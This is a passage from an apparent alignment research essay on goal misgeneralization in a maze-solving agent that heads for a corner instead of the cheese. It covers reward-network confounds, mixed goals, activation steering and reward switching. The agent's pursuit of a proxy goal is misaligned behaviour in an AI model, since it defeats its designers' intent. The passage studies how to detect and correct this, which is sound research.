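### Whether the reward network learned about cheese

The reward network, too, could have learned to fit GPT-4's preferences partly by rewarding closeness to the corner rather than to the cheese. Its 158 training episodes came from a mouse that already tended to go to the corner, so the cheese was probably near the corner more often in the successful episodes than in the failures. As in CoinRun, accurate labels alone would not prevent the network from learning to reward the wrong thing.

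Researchers could test for this by showing the network the same maze several times with the mouse and cheese in different places. If the network gave a high reward when the mouse was in the corner and the cheese was far away, it would be reinforcing the wrong goal. Recording episodes from several policies, including one that moves at random, would also make successes less dependent on the corner.

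### A mouse with two goals

A higher test reward doesn't necessarily mean that the mouse has replaced one goal with another. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained with the cheese in a 5 × 5 corner region. The agent reached the cheese in 71% of about 5,000 mazes with a fork where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner.

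A formula based on three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the policy's choices with 82% accuracy. Straight-line distance mattered even after accounting for the number of steps needed to reach the cheese. This suggests that the same policy pursues the cheese in some situations and the corner in others, depending partly on how close the cheese appears.

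Mini and colleagues then found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer of the network tracked the position of the cheese. They could often send the mouse to a different part of the maze by changing just one of that layer's 32,768 values. So the network represented the cheese, even though the mouse sometimes didn't go to it.

These findings make average test rewards difficult to interpret. Suppose a new reward raises the average from 6 to 7, so the mouse finds the cheese in 70% of mazes instead of 60%. It might now pursue the cheese from slightly further away but still go to the corner when the cheese is more distant. To detect this, researchers could count its choices at forks, grouped by distance from the cheese, before and after the reward changes. This mixture of goals might also explain why GPT-4's reward helped most at size 4, since a mouse with both tendencies may need only a small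 push to favour the cheese more often.

Changing the reward earlier might also work better. When Brown and Young trained agents on two objects in turn, the agents gave more weight to a feature both objects shared and learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. In Barj and Sautory's experiment, the cheese stays near the corner after the switch, so its location could act as the shared feature, although Brown and Young studied colours and shapes, and locations may behave differently. Switching rewards after, say, 10 million steps as well as 50 million would show whether the mouse's early preference for the corner makes the mouse harder to correct.
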